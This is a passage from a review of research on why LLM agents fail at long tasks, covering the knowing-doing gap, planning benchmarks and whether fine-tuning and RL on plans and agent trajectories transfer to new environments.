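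By the horizon formula, GPT-5's result implies that it got about 99.99% of steps right, against 99.95% for Claude Sonnet 4. That difference would be too small to notice on a quiz, but it lets GPT-5 complete tasks five times as long. A model could in principle add a list of numbers all at once instead of in order, so Sinha and colleagues repeated the test with chains of matrix multiplications, which are harder to do in parallel. Again, models failed almost immediately without reasoning and did far better with it.

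All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and by GPT-5 the problem had largely disappeared for steps as simple as these. Real tasks are harder. To look for self-conditioning there, Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures of agents on three benchmarks. They estimate that something similar occurred in about 20% of the failures on GAIA, 48% on ALFWorld, a simulated household, and 33% on WebShop, a mock shopping site. One shopping agent got stuck endlessly rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results.

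These percentages are rough because they depend on human judgement of what counts as repeating a mistake. Some of the cases were also bad plans caused by an earlier error. If the delivery agent treats a parcel as still at the depot when it is already in the van, it will plan a pointless return trip, which better planning would not have prevented.

### Working out the right action and taking another

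Some failures involve neither a poor plan nor a mistake in carrying it out. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, studied them with bandit games, in which the player has 50 presses to collect as much reward as possible from several buttons. Each button gives random rewards around a fixed average that the player doesn't know. Pressing the best button so far brings a decent reward now, but pressing an untried one might reveal something better.

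A standard rule for this trade-off, the upper confidence bound or UCB, adds a bonus to each button's average so far. The bonus shrinks each time the player presses that button. Untried buttons take priority over the others. In one example from the paper, the green button has averaged 0.54 over four presses and gets a bonus of 0.50, for a score of 1.04. The red button has averaged 1.13 over three presses and gets a bonus of 0.58, for a score of 1.71, so the player should press red.

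Schmied and colleagues told Gemma2 27B, an open Google model from 2024, to write out this rule, calculate the scores and act on them. They ran 64 games of 50 presses and counted a rationale as correct if it gave the highest score to the right button, even when the arithmetic was slightly off. 87% of the rationales were correct, but in most of these cases the model then chose the highest-scoring button among those it had already tried, which is called the "greedy" choice. The greedy share is 64% in the paper's introduction and 58% in its detailed results, where only 21% of actions followed the rule.

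The greedy button and the right button can differ only while some buttons remain untried. So the model failed by pressing a button it had already tried when, by its own calculation, a new one was right. In ordinary play with ten buttons, the 27B model tried only 6.5 of them on average, and it rarely tried a new one after the first ten presses.

The smallest model, Gemma2 2B, had a cruder fault. After seeing one action repeated many times in its history, it chose that action again 96% of the time, even when the reward was low. The 27B model did this only 14% of the time. The fault resembles self-conditioning, and Schmied and colleagues likewise suspect that it comes from training models to imitate text.

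### How much reinforcement learning helped

Schmied and colleagues then used RL to train the 2B and 9B models on the models' own attempts at the bandit games. The models wrote a short rationale before each press, and training reinforced the rationales and actions that led to higher rewards. Both models had lower regret after training, meaning they lost less reward compared with always pressing the best button. The share of buttons that the 2B model tried rose by 12 percentage points. When the history contained up to ten repeats of one action, the 2B model copied that action 35% of the time, down from 70% before training, but it still copied heavily after many repeats.

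A small change to the reward made a bigger difference to exploration. When the model got one extra point for each new button it tried, the share of buttons it explored rose from 50% to 70%. RL also worked in tic-tac-toe, where a win counts 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. The 2B model's average result against a random opponent rose from 0.15 to 0.75. Against a strong search program, the model went from losing almost every game to drawing.

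Schmied and colleagues conclude that RL narrows the knowing-doing gap, but their evidence is indirect. They measured the gap in the 27B model and trained only the two smaller models, which they report explored better and had lower regret after training. Those models might have improved because they calculated better, because they acted on their calculations more often, or for both reasons. They report no figures from after training to compare with the 87% and 58%.

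Two of their comparisons suggest that RL is not the only remedy. When they fine-tuned the 2B model on 32,000 games played by the UCB rule, it matched the rule's regret, which RL on its own had not achieved, whether or not the examples included the written calculations. And when the only change was to make the models try every button once at the start, the 27B model nearly matched the rule without any training. It could choose well among buttons it knew about but didn't collect that information on its own. However, few real tasks come with a near-optimal rule to copy or a list of options short enough to try one by one.

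*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) found a similar reluctance to gather information. Agents were given up to five blocks and had to build the tallest possible two-block tower. Each measurement of a block's height had a random error of about 10%, but agents could measure as often as they liked. Averaging 16 measurements of an 8-centimetre block reduces the typical error from 0.8 centimetres to about 0.2.

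Everitt and colleagues tested each model on the separate parts of a task, then calculated how well it would do on the whole task if it used those abilities fully. Most models did worse than calculated, and telling them to try harder helped only somewhat. For example, most models took enough measurements to estimate a block's height reasonably well when that was the whole task, but they often took too few and picked the wrong blocks when it was the first stage of building a tower. All the models were from 2025 or earlier. None was a reasoning model, because the reasoning models the researchers tried kept making up the environment's replies.

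### Looking inside a reasoning model

*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) examined the gap in a model that reasons, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b. The model had to cross a 9 × 9 grid, pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. At each of 3,194 decisions, it saw the full map and chose one of four directions.

Okcu and colleagues trained probes, small classifiers that read the model's position and the state of the key and door from its internal activity. They treated the probes' output as the model's belief about where it was. They also inferred from its choices how much it valued being in each state, a method called inverse reinforcement learning. The belief-action gap is the value that the model gives up by not taking the best action according to its own belief and its own values:

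R = max over a′ of Σ q(s) g(s, a′) − Σ q(s) g(s, a)

Here q(s) is the probability that the decoded belief assigns to state s, g(s, a) is the inferred value of the state that action a leads to, and a is the action the model took. If R is zero, the model took the best action available, judged by its decoded belief and the inferred values.

When Okcu and colleagues forced an immediate answer, the average gap was 0.467. After the model had reasoned, it was 0.268, about 43% lower, which means the model's actions had become more consistent with its belief. Better knowledge of the grid doesn't explain this, since the belief became vaguer as measured by the probes, which could identify the model's exact position 34.8% of the time before reasoning and only 13.1% afterwards.

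The size of the reduction is uncertain. Okcu and colleagues fitted separate value models before and after reasoning, so the two figures may not be on quite the same scale. The before-reasoning value model predicted only 29.2% of the language model's actions in held-out test states, where guessing among four directions would get 25%. The after-reasoning value model predicted 45.2%.

Other results from the same experiments don't depend on inferred values. In three examples where the agent walked into a wall, the model had correctly reported, when asked separately, that the way was blocked. Okcu and colleagues also interrupted the reasoning at many points and made the model choose an action. In the decisions for which they had also asked about the state of the grid, the chosen action changed 682 times. Only 14 of these changes came with a switch between right and wrong in any of the model's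 answers about the grid, so new information about the grid rarely explained the change.

The written reasoning strongly influenced the action. When Okcu and colleagues added one sentence asserting that the model's second choice was correct, the model always switched if it had given its first choice a probability below 0.7. It still switched 62.5% of the time when that probability was 0.95 or more. They could also read how decided the model was from its internal activity at one point, but changing the activity there had much less effect. This is a little encouraging for training on written reasoning, because the text evidently affects what the agent does. But the experiment covered only one small model on one grid, with no hidden information and no unexpected events.

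### Recognising a problem and still paying for it

*STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) tested larger commercial models on a longer task. Each model spent 26 simulated weeks ordering stock for an electronics importer. Six hidden conditions changed during that time: demand, the supplier's health, freight prices, congestion at the port, product quality and the state of the Suez Canal. The model could observe only symptoms, such as longer waits for a berth. Shipping a unit by sea cost $4 and took three weeks, air freight cost $15, and each unit of unmet demand cost $20. With every order, the model had to write an assessment of what was happening.

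This allowed Deb and Krishnan to score understanding and action separately. Another language model read the written statements to see whether they named the real problems. For the costs, Deb and Krishnan compared each run with two automatic policies. One was a simple restocking rule that ignored all the symptoms. The other saw exactly what the model saw, kept a running probability for every hidden condition and chose the cheapest response across about 200 simulated futures. The skill score places a run between them:

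skill = (cost of the simple rule − cost of the model) / (cost of the simple rule − cost of the informed policy)

In one game, the simple rule cost $9,101 and the informed policy cost $6,932, a difference of $2,169. Claude Sonnet 5 spent $8,539, which was $562 less than the simple rule, so its skill score was 562 / 2,169, or 0.26. A negative score means the model would have done better to ignore the news.

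| Model | Problems it named | Average skill | Games in which it beat the simple rule | Correctly diagnosed weeks that still ran out of stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.62 | 42 of 50 | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.49 | 40 of 50 | 34% |
| Grok 4.5 | 87% | −0.13 | 21 of 50 | 24% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | −0.23 | 28 of 50 | 26% |

All four models named most problems, usually in the week the problems began. The two with negative scores named them slightly sooner than the other two. In games with long port congestion and rising demand, each model ran out of stock in 34–43% of the weeks in which it had correctly named a problem.

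That last figure is easy to misread. Every model ran out of stock more often in weeks when it had spotted a problem than in weeks when it had missed one, because severe problems are easier to spot. A shortage can also result from an order placed three weeks earlier. Deb and Krishnan point out both problems and don't use the figure to rank models. The figure also measures only shortages, which a model can avoid by spending far too much.

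Both kinds of failure appear in the records. In one game, Claude Sonnet 5 diagnosed the port congestion but then stopped ordering because it had 104 units on the way, many of which were stuck behind that congestion. It finished with four weeks of empty shelves, each costing between $660 and $823. DeepSeek-V4-Pro correctly identified a canal closure that lasted two weeks. It then locked in its freight rate for four weeks, paid for air freight, and ordered 80 more units when 117 were already on their way and customers were buying about 20 a week. It was still paying for storage after the closure ended.

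Deb and Krishnan call this a knowing-doing gap, but it differs from the one in the bandit games. There, Gemma2 identified the right button but pressed another. DeepSeek-V4-Pro identified the canal closure but still had to work out how many units to order. Choosing the size and timing of a response is planning in the ordinary sense, and much of what *STOCKTAKE* measures is poor planning after a correct diagnosis. Counting stranded stock as available looks more like losing track of the state of the world.

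The benchmark has other limits. It covers a single product in a synthetic business, and each model played each game once. The informed policy also knew the true probabilities behind the simulation, while the models had only a description in words. This makes a perfect score hard to reach, but it doesn't explain why models lost to a rule that ignored the symptoms.

### Planning errors in their own right

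Grading plans before anyone carries them out gives more direct evidence about planning. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did this for 12 models from 2024 and 2025, using 4,209 cases from 22 kinds of work. The model either wrote a complete plan with every tool call or saw a partly finished run and chose the next one, two or three actions. A language model then judged whether the plan was logical, executable and sufficient for the task.

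GPT-5 did best at writing complete plans, but a quarter of its plans were wrong. The most common fault, in 16% of its plans, was breaking an explicit instruction or constraint. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 64% of complete plans right, GPT-4o 20%, and the weakest open model 8%. Every model did better at choosing the next few actions. GPT-4o got 58% right on that task, compared with 20% for complete plans. Sun and colleagues found the same difference when they asked both kinds of question about the same tasks.

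Irrelevant tools caused particular trouble for complete plans. When Sun and colleagues added up to ten tools that looked useful but weren't, GPT-5's success fell from 77% to 55% at writing complete plans, but only from 85% to 79% at choosing the next actions. A complete plan offers many chances to pick a wrong tool and no feedback to reveal the mistake, so the horizon formula also applies to the steps within a plan.

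Models were also bad at recognising that no plan would work. GPT-5 refused 80% of tasks with contradictory requirements, but only 40% of those that lacked essential information. When Sun and colleagues removed a tool that a task needed, Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 16% of the time.

Earlier work suggests that models break constraints partly because the constraints have little influence on their plans. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revealing the Barriers of Language Agents in Planning*, blanked out parts of the prompt and measured how much this changed the probability of each step in a model's plan. On a scale where 100 would mean complete dominance, the stated constraints scored below 25 for every model. The goal's influence also faded as the plan went on, so the later steps in a travel itinerary had less to do with what the traveller had asked for. OpenAI's o1-preview produced an acceptable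 itinerary only 15.6% of the time. That figure is now out of date, and GPT-5's lead over GPT-4o in the newer benchmark shows how quickly planning improved in a little over a year.

The most useful experiment for separating planning from execution changed only the plan. Sun and colleagues had three models write plans for 200 tasks in each of two simulated environments. Gemini 3 Pro criticised each plan without revealing the solution, and the original model revised it. The researchers then ran the tasks with both versions of each plan. On τ²-bench, a test of customer-service work, the share of Gemini 2.5 Flash's plans that passed as correct rose from 43% to 83.5%, but its average reward on the tasks rose only from 0.62 to 0.69. For GPT-4o, the share of correct plans rose from 35% to 65.5% and the average reward from 0.56 to 0.63.

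Better plans led to better results in all six combinations of model and environment, but the results improved much less than the plans did. If each task earns either full reward or none, at least 19% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's tasks succeeded before the revisions even though the judge had marked their plans wrong, and at least 14% failed after the revisions even though the judge had marked their plans right. An agent can depart from a bad plan once it sees the results of its actions, and it can also carry out a good plan badly. The judge may also have been too generous to the revised plans, since the models had revised them to meet the judge's criteria.

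### What each failure would need from training data

Poor planning is therefore one of several failures, and each calls for different data. Worked plans help little when agents lose track of a task's state, because the agent in the running-sum test lost track even though it already had the plan. Long tasks with an automatic check suit this failure better. The self-conditioning that Sinha and colleagues found is another reason to keep mistakes in the training records. Developers can do this and still train the model only on the repair, by setting the weight mₜ in the imitation loss to zero for the mistaken step.

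Some of these failures can be fixed without training data. The harness can keep the list of parcels in a file, delete stale parts of the history or pass the arithmetic to a calculator. This leaves fewer steps that the agent can get wrong, but it still has to use these tools reliably.

To close the knowing-doing gap, training data has to teach the action as well as the explanation. Gemma2 could already write correct rationales, so more examples of rationales alone would teach it something it could already do. Rewarding outcomes trains the choice itself, and the bonus for untried buttons shows that developers may need to reward gathering information separately. The games in *STOCKTAKE* require a different kind of practice, in which the agent lives with the consequences of an order for weeks and learns that ordering too little and ordering too much are both expensive. Deb and Krishnan's simulator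 can generate new games from a number, so developers could in principle use them to train agents as well as test them.

Training on planning data is a reasonable way to address planning errors themselves. The results of Sun and colleagues suggest that the examples should include several constraints at once, tools that are present but irrelevant, and tasks where the right response is to ask for information or refuse. The rules should also vary from one example to the next, because a model trained on fixed rules can learn to plan without reading them, which is a problem if they change. Xie and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-7B on 100 correct plans for stacking blocks, and its success rate rose from 2.4% to 45.4%. When they removed the description of the rules from the prompt, the fine-tuned model still scored 45.4%.

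## Does copying expert plans and agent records carry over to new tasks?

An agent that works across websites, companies and tools will keep encountering new rules. This is a problem if it has learned to plan without reading them, as Xie and colleagues' block-stacking model did. Supervised fine-tuning on worked plans and trajectories is the simplest way to train on planning data, and several groups have tested whether its gains carry over to new rules or settings. The gains from formal plans mostly don't. Results for agent trajectories are mixed, and much of the gain seems to come from learning to write commands in a form that the environment accepts.

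### What the model learns to match

The imitation loss introduced earlier is usually computed only on the tokens the expert produced. For a formal plan, these are the plan itself, and the problem description serves only as context. For a trajectory, they are the agent's thoughts and actions.

The loss measures how closely the model matches the expert's text, not whether the plan works. Suppose the van has parcels for two equally distant clinics. It can visit either one first, but the expert's plan has to pick an order. A model that gives each order a probability of one half adds ln 2, or about 0.69, to its loss at that point, even though both orders work. A model that is confident and correct about every word except one clinic's name can have a low average loss, but its plan sends a parcel to the wrong place.

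A model can also reach a low loss by learning only that plans start with a drive to the depot, without learning to check where the van is. In formal planning, researchers test for this on a held-out domain, meaning a different set of action definitions.

### Formal plans in unfamiliar domains

Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test in *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning*. They fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model with 1.7 billion parameters, on problems from ten domains of the 2023 International Planning Competition. A program generated 4,000 problems per domain, a conventional planner solved them, and a validator called VAL confirmed every solution. The model trained on four fifths of these 40,000 examples, and the rest was used to monitor training. They then tested the model on 100 new problems from each of the ten domains and 250 from each of two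 unseen domains, Rover and Briefcase.

After three passes through the data, 82.9% of the model's plans for the familiar domains were valid, meaning that every action was allowed and the plan reached the goal. The rate ranged from 100% in two domains to 56% in Parking and 16% in Satellite. In Rover and Briefcase, the model produced no valid plans in 250 attempts per domain. Its true success rate in each is very probably below about 1.2%, so an unlucky choice of problems doesn't explain the result.

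The failed plans had correct syntax, gave each action the right types of object, and rarely broke a precondition, but they looped or wandered without getting closer to the goal. In the delivery example, such a plan would have the van drive legally between the garage and the depot without ever picking up the parcel.

Belcamino and colleagues then changed the training in three ways to find out what the model relied on. In one version, they replaced the names of all actions, objects and conditions with labels such as "a_0" and "o_7", and changed the labels from one problem to the next. The model could no longer use the everyday meaning of "drive" or remember what a name had meant before. Validity in the familiar domains fell to 71.4%, but the change varied widely by domain. Maintenance dropped from 98% to 0%, while Blocksworld, the block-stacking domain, rose from 90% to 100%. So in most of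 the familiar domains, the model could plan from the structure of the problem alone. It may still have recognised each domain by that structure, for example by the number of actions and how many objects each one takes, which would explain why this version also scored 0% in the unseen domains.

Another version kept the names but removed the time stamps, brackets and end marker from the plans. The actions were the same, yet validity fell to 72.2%, and in Blocksworld it fell from 90% to 4%. This suggests that the model's performance depended closely on the exact text it was trained on. Results for a single domain are noisy, though. The original version's Blocksworld score went from 96% to 50% to 90% over its three passes, and Belcamino and colleagues ran each version only once.

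The last change added a reward. After one pass of imitation in the compact format, the model wrote three plans for each problem, and VAL checked them. A valid plan earned 1 point, a legal plan that missed the goal earned 0.1, a plan that broke a precondition lost 0.1, and one with a syntax error earned 0. The score in the familiar domains rose from 51.9% to 78.1%, and Blocksworld recovered to 92%, but the score in the unseen domains remained at 0%. Because this reward doesn't depend on matching the planner's text, copying that text can't fully explain the failure in unseen domains. But all the practice problems came from the ten familiar domains, so the model could earn more reward without learning anything that would help elsewhere.

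Belcamino and colleagues acknowledge that their 1.7-billion-parameter model is tiny by current standards and that ten domains may be too few to learn general planning from. But a model four times the size had done no better on unseen domains. *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* (Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn, 2024) fine-tuned Qwen2-7B on eight domains described in ordinary English, with 4,000 problems per domain and plans of 3 to 16 actions. On new problems of the same length, 99.3% of the model's plans were valid, but none were valid in two unseen domains. The model also failed completely on versions of two familiar domains in which misleading words replaced the usual names, often repeating irrelevant actions from its training domains.

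Even in familiar domains, only 34.8% of the model's plans were valid when tasks needed 17 to 32 actions. These plans are about two and a half times as long as the training plans, so if the model had kept the same accuracy per step, the horizon formula would predict a success rate of about 98%. An accumulation of rare mistakes therefore doesn't explain the low rate, and the model had apparently learned something specific to short plans.

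Huang and colleagues also counted executable plans, in which every action is allowed at the time it happens, whether or not the plan reaches the goal. In the unseen domains, 20.1% of the basic model's plans were executable. Shuffling the order of the sentences in the training problems, so that the model couldn't rely on their position, raised this to 75.5%. When the model was also trained to write out the conditions and effects of each action, it reached 100%. The share of valid plans stayed at 0% both times, so even when every plan followed the unfamiliar rules, none reached the goal.

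Two other versions did slightly better in the unseen domains, so even a model of this size can produce some valid plans there. One learned to restate the goal and count the remaining steps before each action, and 5.5% of its plans in those domains were valid, but its score on long plans fell from 35.0% to 12.1%. The other was trained with RL on a tenth of the long problems, with partial credit for overlap with the planner's solution, and reached 12.5% in the unseen domains.

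### Choosing from a fixed list

*Training the Orchestrator* (Mangannavar, Dugar and colleagues, June 2026) reported much better transfer from a model that had much less to do. In this system, a user describes a problem in ordinary language, a language model drafts a PDDL version, and a conventional planner searches for a solution. When this fails, an orchestrator uses the error messages to pick one of 21 specialists to repair the draft or the plan. Most of the specialists are language models prompted to make a particular repair, such as removing invented conditions, and a few are ordinary programs, such as one that reorders actions. The planner then tries again, for up to ten rounds.

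The orchestrator, Meta's open model Llama-3-8B, was trained on GPT-5-mini's choices, using only runs that ended in a valid plan. About 200 such runs, expanded by rewording and then filtered, supplied 12,000 to 15,000 decisions. The loss counted only one token per decision, the number of the chosen specialist.

On problems from the 11 domains used in training, the small orchestrator did better than its teacher, GPT-5-mini. It solved 94.9% of the problems in PlanBench, a set of planning tests, while GPT-5-mini solved 91.6%. Mangannavar and colleagues then retrained it on seven of the domains and tested it on the other four. Its success rate fell by about 5 percentage points on PlanBench-style domains and about 8 on classical planning problems.

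A fixed list of choices is likely to transfer better because each choice means the same thing in every domain. An error message about an invented condition calls for the same specialist whether the problem involves delivering parcels or mixing cocktails. In a new domain, the orchestrator still picks from the same list, whereas the models of Belcamino and Huang had to put together sequences of actions that no training example contained. The orchestrator also can't write a malformed answer, and it leaves the search for a plan to the planner.

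The orchestrator also gets several chances to choose the right specialist. If it has a 30% chance of doing so in each round, and wrong choices do no harm, its chance of choosing the right one at least once in ten rounds is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. A model that writes a 16-step plan in one go, with a 90% chance of getting each step right, gets the whole plan right only about 19% of the time (0.9¹⁶).

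It is hard to say how much the training contributed to the held-out results, because Mangannavar and colleagues compared their orchestrator with GPT-5-mini and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, but not with an untrained Llama-3-8B or a random choice of specialists. Simple rules also make about a third of the decisions without using the model. The held-out domains with the largest drops were disguised versions of block stacking and logistics, so not all of the held-out domains were new in substance. The study is good evidence that a small model can learn when to call for which repair and that this skill carries over to held-out domains, but it provides little evidence that the model learned to plan.

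### Agent trajectories in 2023 and 2024

Unlike formal plans, trajectories show an agent reacting to results, a skill that could carry over better to new tasks. The early experiments used models far weaker than today's, so their scores are dated, but their comparisons are still useful.

*FireAct* (Chen and colleagues) fine-tuned models on 500 successful GPT-4 runs with a search tool and found large gains on the type of question used in training. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, Llama-2-7B rose from 14.8% to 26.2% and GPT-3.5 from 31.4% to 39.2%. The closest thing to a held-out test was Bamboogle, a set of 125 questions that a single search can't answer, but it used the same tool and much the same style of question as the training data. The fine-tuned GPT-3.5 got 44.0% right, four questions more than the same model with examples in its prompt (40.8%).

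Chen and colleagues got a more encouraging result when they made the search tool unreliable. When it returned nothing half the time, the fine-tuned GPT-3.5's score fell from 39.2% to 33.6%, while the prompted model's fell from 31.4% to 20.8%. When it returned random results half the time, the fine-tuned model lost 2 points and the prompted one lost almost 9. This is probably because the training runs included useless search results and GPT-4's reactions to them.

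Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *AgentTuning*, were the first to train on trajectories from several different environments. They ran GPT-4, and to a lesser extent GPT-3.5, on six tasks: a simulated household, a shopping site, web navigation, a knowledge base, an operating system and a database. Of about 35,000 instructions, 1,866 produced trajectories good enough to keep. Llama 2 models trained on these trajectories did much better on the same six tasks. The 7B model's success rate on the household task rose from 2% to 84%, above GPT-4's 78%.

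Zeng and colleagues tested their models on six held-out tasks, including science experiments, small computer tasks and a card game. They scaled the scores on each task so that the average model they evaluated would score 1, then averaged the scaled scores across tasks. They also tried training on agent data alone and on general data (ordinary conversations between users and OpenAI's models) alone.

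| Llama 2 model | Before training | Agent data only | General data only | 20% agent, 80% general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 0.38 | 0.09 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| 13B | 0.49 | 0.10 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| 70B | 0.51 | 0.87 | 0.98 | 1.40 |

Trained only on agent data, the two smaller models (7B and 13B) became much worse at new tasks than before. Mixing in general data reversed the decline, which is why most later studies do the same. But nearly all of the improvement in these models came from the general data. At 7B, ordinary conversations account for 0.26 of the 0.29-point improvement, and at 13B, adding agent data to them made the result slightly worse. Only the 70B model clearly gained from agent data on new tasks.

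The 76% improvement reported for the 7B model would look like a success for agent data without the general-only comparison. The held-out tasks were also not fully held out, because Zeng and colleagues tried different mixtures on the 7B model and picked the one that scored best on those tasks.

*Agent-FLAN* (2024) refined the same method. It kept Llama 2 and the six training tasks, added the ToolBench collection of tool-use examples, and concentrated on the written thoughts that come before each action. Its held-out tests covered complex questions, web browsing, science experiments and tool use. Later researchers often compared their own methods against it, and two of them found serious weaknesses in it.

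### More environments

*AGENTGEN* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to generate 592 environments, far more than six or seven. To keep them varied, each prompt included a different snippet of text. A question about peanut butter powder, for example, led to an environment in which a nutritionist compiles a recipe book. GPT-4 wrote the rules in PDDL, then wrote tasks and made some easier and others harder. A conventional planner solved the tasks, producing 7,246 trajectories.

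The study's "in-domain" tests used four environments also written in PDDL, with tasks such as changing a tyre and mixing cocktails. The training data included no trajectories from these environments, so even these tests measured transfer to new rules. Llama-3.1-8B's average progress towards the goal rose from 3.0% to 33.3%, and it completed 15% of the tasks, up from none. The "out-of-domain" tests used a simulated household, a grid world called BabyAI and a collection of text adventure games called Jericho. The model's success rate on these tests rose from 6.0% to 16.0%.

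These results contrast sharply with the 0% that Belcamino and Huang found, although all three studies trained on plans from a conventional planner. Several differences could explain the gap. Hu and colleagues used 592 domains, while the other two studies used eight or ten. They also let the model act one step at a time and see each result, so it could detect when it was making no progress. Finally, they trained the 8B model on four parts general data for each part planning data. No experiment has separated the effects of these differences.

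Some evidence suggests that more varied training data helps. Hu and colleagues also trained Llama 3.1 on the 1,866 *AgentTuning* trajectories. This lowered the 8B model's success rate in BabyAI from 17.9% to 10.7%, while training on data from the 592 environments raised it to 32.1%. The 70B model's rate fell from 38.4% to 17.9% with the *AgentTuning* data and rose to 42.0% with data from the 592 environments. The two datasets also differ in size and in who produced the trajectories, so variety may not be the only cause.

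For the larger model, though, even the varied data added little. In the PDDL tests, Llama-3.1-70B's success rate rose from 56.7% to 58.3%, or from 34 to 35 tasks out of 60. Hu and colleagues also picked the best of several saved versions of the model by its score on these same tests. The gain in the other three environments, from 21.8% to 25.5%, is more trustworthy because those environments weren't used to pick the version.

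### When the same actions have different names

In *AgentRefine*, Fu, He and colleagues (2025) checked whether agents had memorised their training environment. They changed the wording or word order of the available actions in ALFWorld, the simulated household, but kept the actions' meaning, the rooms, the objects and the tasks the same. They tested Llama-3-8B trained on either *Agent-FLAN*'s data or AgentGym, another collection of trajectories. Both datasets include ALFWorld.

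*Agent-FLAN*'s success rate was 67.2% with the original wording. With the five rewordings, it ranged from 1.5% to 52.2% and averaged 31%. AgentGym's fell from 61.9% to an average of 31%, with a low of 5.9%. Meta's general-purpose version of Llama-3-8B succeeded only 22.4% of the time with the original wording, but its average with the rewordings was only slightly lower, at 21%.

The model learned something from both collections that carried over to new wording, since it usually still did better than the general-purpose version. But around half of its apparent skill depended on the exact phrases. An agent faces the same kind of change when a company renames the buttons in its software, and no user would expect that to halve the agent's success.

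Scores in other environments were worse still.

| Training of Llama-3-8B | ALFWorld (household) | BabyAI (grid world) | SciWorld (science experiments) | PDDL tasks | Jericho (text adventures) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's general-purpose version | 22.4% | 45.5% | 7.8% | 10.0% | 0% |
| *Agent-FLAN* data | 67.2%* | 25.0% | 1.1% | 8.3% | 0% |
| AgentGym data | 61.9%* | 47.3%* | 18.9%* | 1.7% | 0% |
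| *AgentRefine* data | 44.8% | 37.5% | 14.4% | 16.6% | 10.0% |

\* The training data includes this environment.

Outside the environments in their training data, *Agent-FLAN* and AgentGym never beat Meta's general-purpose version. In one run in the science environment, for example, the *Agent-FLAN* model looked for a fork in the kitchen even though the instructions said it was in the bedroom. It also tried to visit drawers and countertops, which exist in ALFWorld but not in the science environment.

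The last row shows Fu and colleagues' remedy, which was to train on more varied data that included mistakes. GPT-4o generated environments from descriptions of different people, then simulated both the environment and the agent. Each trajectory had to contain at least two errors that the agent corrected after seeing the result. Training gave the erroneous turns zero weight. The resulting model beat Meta's version in four of the five environments, and rewording the actions in ALFWorld didn't reduce its performance.

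Fu and colleagues tested the effect of the errors separately, using 8,000 training examples. When they removed the errors and corrections, success fell from 21.7% to 11.7% on the PDDL tasks and from 37.1% to 30.4% in BabyAI, but did not change in ALFWorld. When they kept the errors but trained the model to reproduce them, success fell to 23.2% in BabyAI and from 48.5% to 29.9% in ALFWorld. This supports the earlier suggestion that training should keep errors in the record but reward only the corrections.

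It may also explain why a similar idea failed for Huang and colleagues. They inserted wrong actions into plans, each followed by a marker that cancelled it, and apparently trained the model on the wrong actions too. The model learned to recognise about 98% of wrong steps, but it didn't produce more valid plans. The inserted errors were also artificial, since they were copied from later in the same plan and no environment responded to them.

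Fu and colleagues' remedy didn't work as well for a larger model. Llama-3-70B trained on the *AgentRefine* data tied with Meta's general-purpose version in ALFWorld and did worse in the other four environments, scoring 17.7% against 42.2% in the science environment. Meta's version had been through much more general training, including RL, so a company with access to such a model would have got worse results by replacing that training with agent trajectories.

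### Better form or better choices

Learning to write valid commands can raise an agent's score a great deal even if its choices don't improve. Suppose a task takes ten commands, one malformed command ends the run, and the agent's choices are good enough to succeed half the time. If it writes each command correctly 80% of the time, it completes about 5% of tasks, because the chance that all ten commands are valid is about 11% (0.8¹⁰). If training raises that 80% to 99%, it completes about 45%, roughly eight times as many.

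Much of the early progress appears to be of this kind. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, Llama models couldn't learn the required format of thoughts and actions from 100 or 200 examples, and their scores rose sharply only with 500. Zeng and colleagues found that most of Llama 2's original failures were basic errors, such as invalid actions and endless repetition, and that training greatly reduced them. They concluded that the model already had the ability and that training had activated it.

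The study's own results on MiniWoB++, a set of small computer tasks, support the same conclusion. Before training, Llama 2's 70B model scored 0.7% and its 13B model scored 19.6%. A larger model in the same family is unlikely to be so much worse at deciding what to click, so the 70B model was probably answering in the wrong format. After training, it scored 60.7%. The 70B model's total improvement on held-out tasks is the study's most impressive result, and MiniWoB++ accounts for more than a third of it.

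The format of the test can matter just as much. Hu and colleagues reported a 0% success rate in ALFWorld for the original *Agent-FLAN* model, although its training data included ALFWorld. Fu and colleagues measured 67.2% for Llama 3 trained on the same data. The two tests used different base models, but they also used different prompts. Hu and colleagues asked for actions alone, while *Agent-FLAN* had learned to write a thought before each action, as Fu and colleagues' test required. The 0% score probably reflects this mismatch more than the model's ability to do household tasks.

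Huang and colleagues separated the two effects most clearly by counting executable plans. Imitation taught the model to obey new rules completely but not to reach new goals. Belcamino and colleagues reached the same conclusion by reading the failed plans. In Fu and colleagues' rewording test, the right choice stayed the same and only its form changed, so the drop in score shows how much performance depended on form. In the orchestrator study, any number from 0 to 20 is a legal answer, which removes the problem of separating the two effects. But the study didn't include an untrained model for comparison, so it can't show how much the choices improved.

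The gains were smaller for models that could already write valid commands. GPT-3.5 improved by 7.8 points on the question type it was trained on and by 3.2 on Bamboogle. Llama-3.1-70B completed one more PDDL task and improved by 3.7 points in the other environments.

This also explains why Zeng and colleagues found that the largest model benefited most from agent data, while Hu and colleagues found that the largest benefited least. Llama 2's 70B model seems to have had considerable ability that it couldn't express in the required form, and a small set of examples was enough to teach it that form. Meta's general training had already taught this to Llama 3.1, so imitation had to improve the model's choices instead. The same is true of current models, so training them on a few thousand copied trajectories is unlikely to produce gains like those of 2023.

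## Does practice with rewards carry over to new environments?

Unlike imitation, RL rewards a model for completing a task, such as getting a parcel to a clinic, by any route that works, and the model learns from its own mistakes. This gives some reason to expect practice in one environment to carry over to others better than copied records do. In experiments so far, it sometimes has, but more often agents have improved greatly in the environments where they trained and very little in others.

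### From four attempts to one update

Most of these experiments use GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024. It is a version of the method described earlier that compares a group of attempts at the same task.

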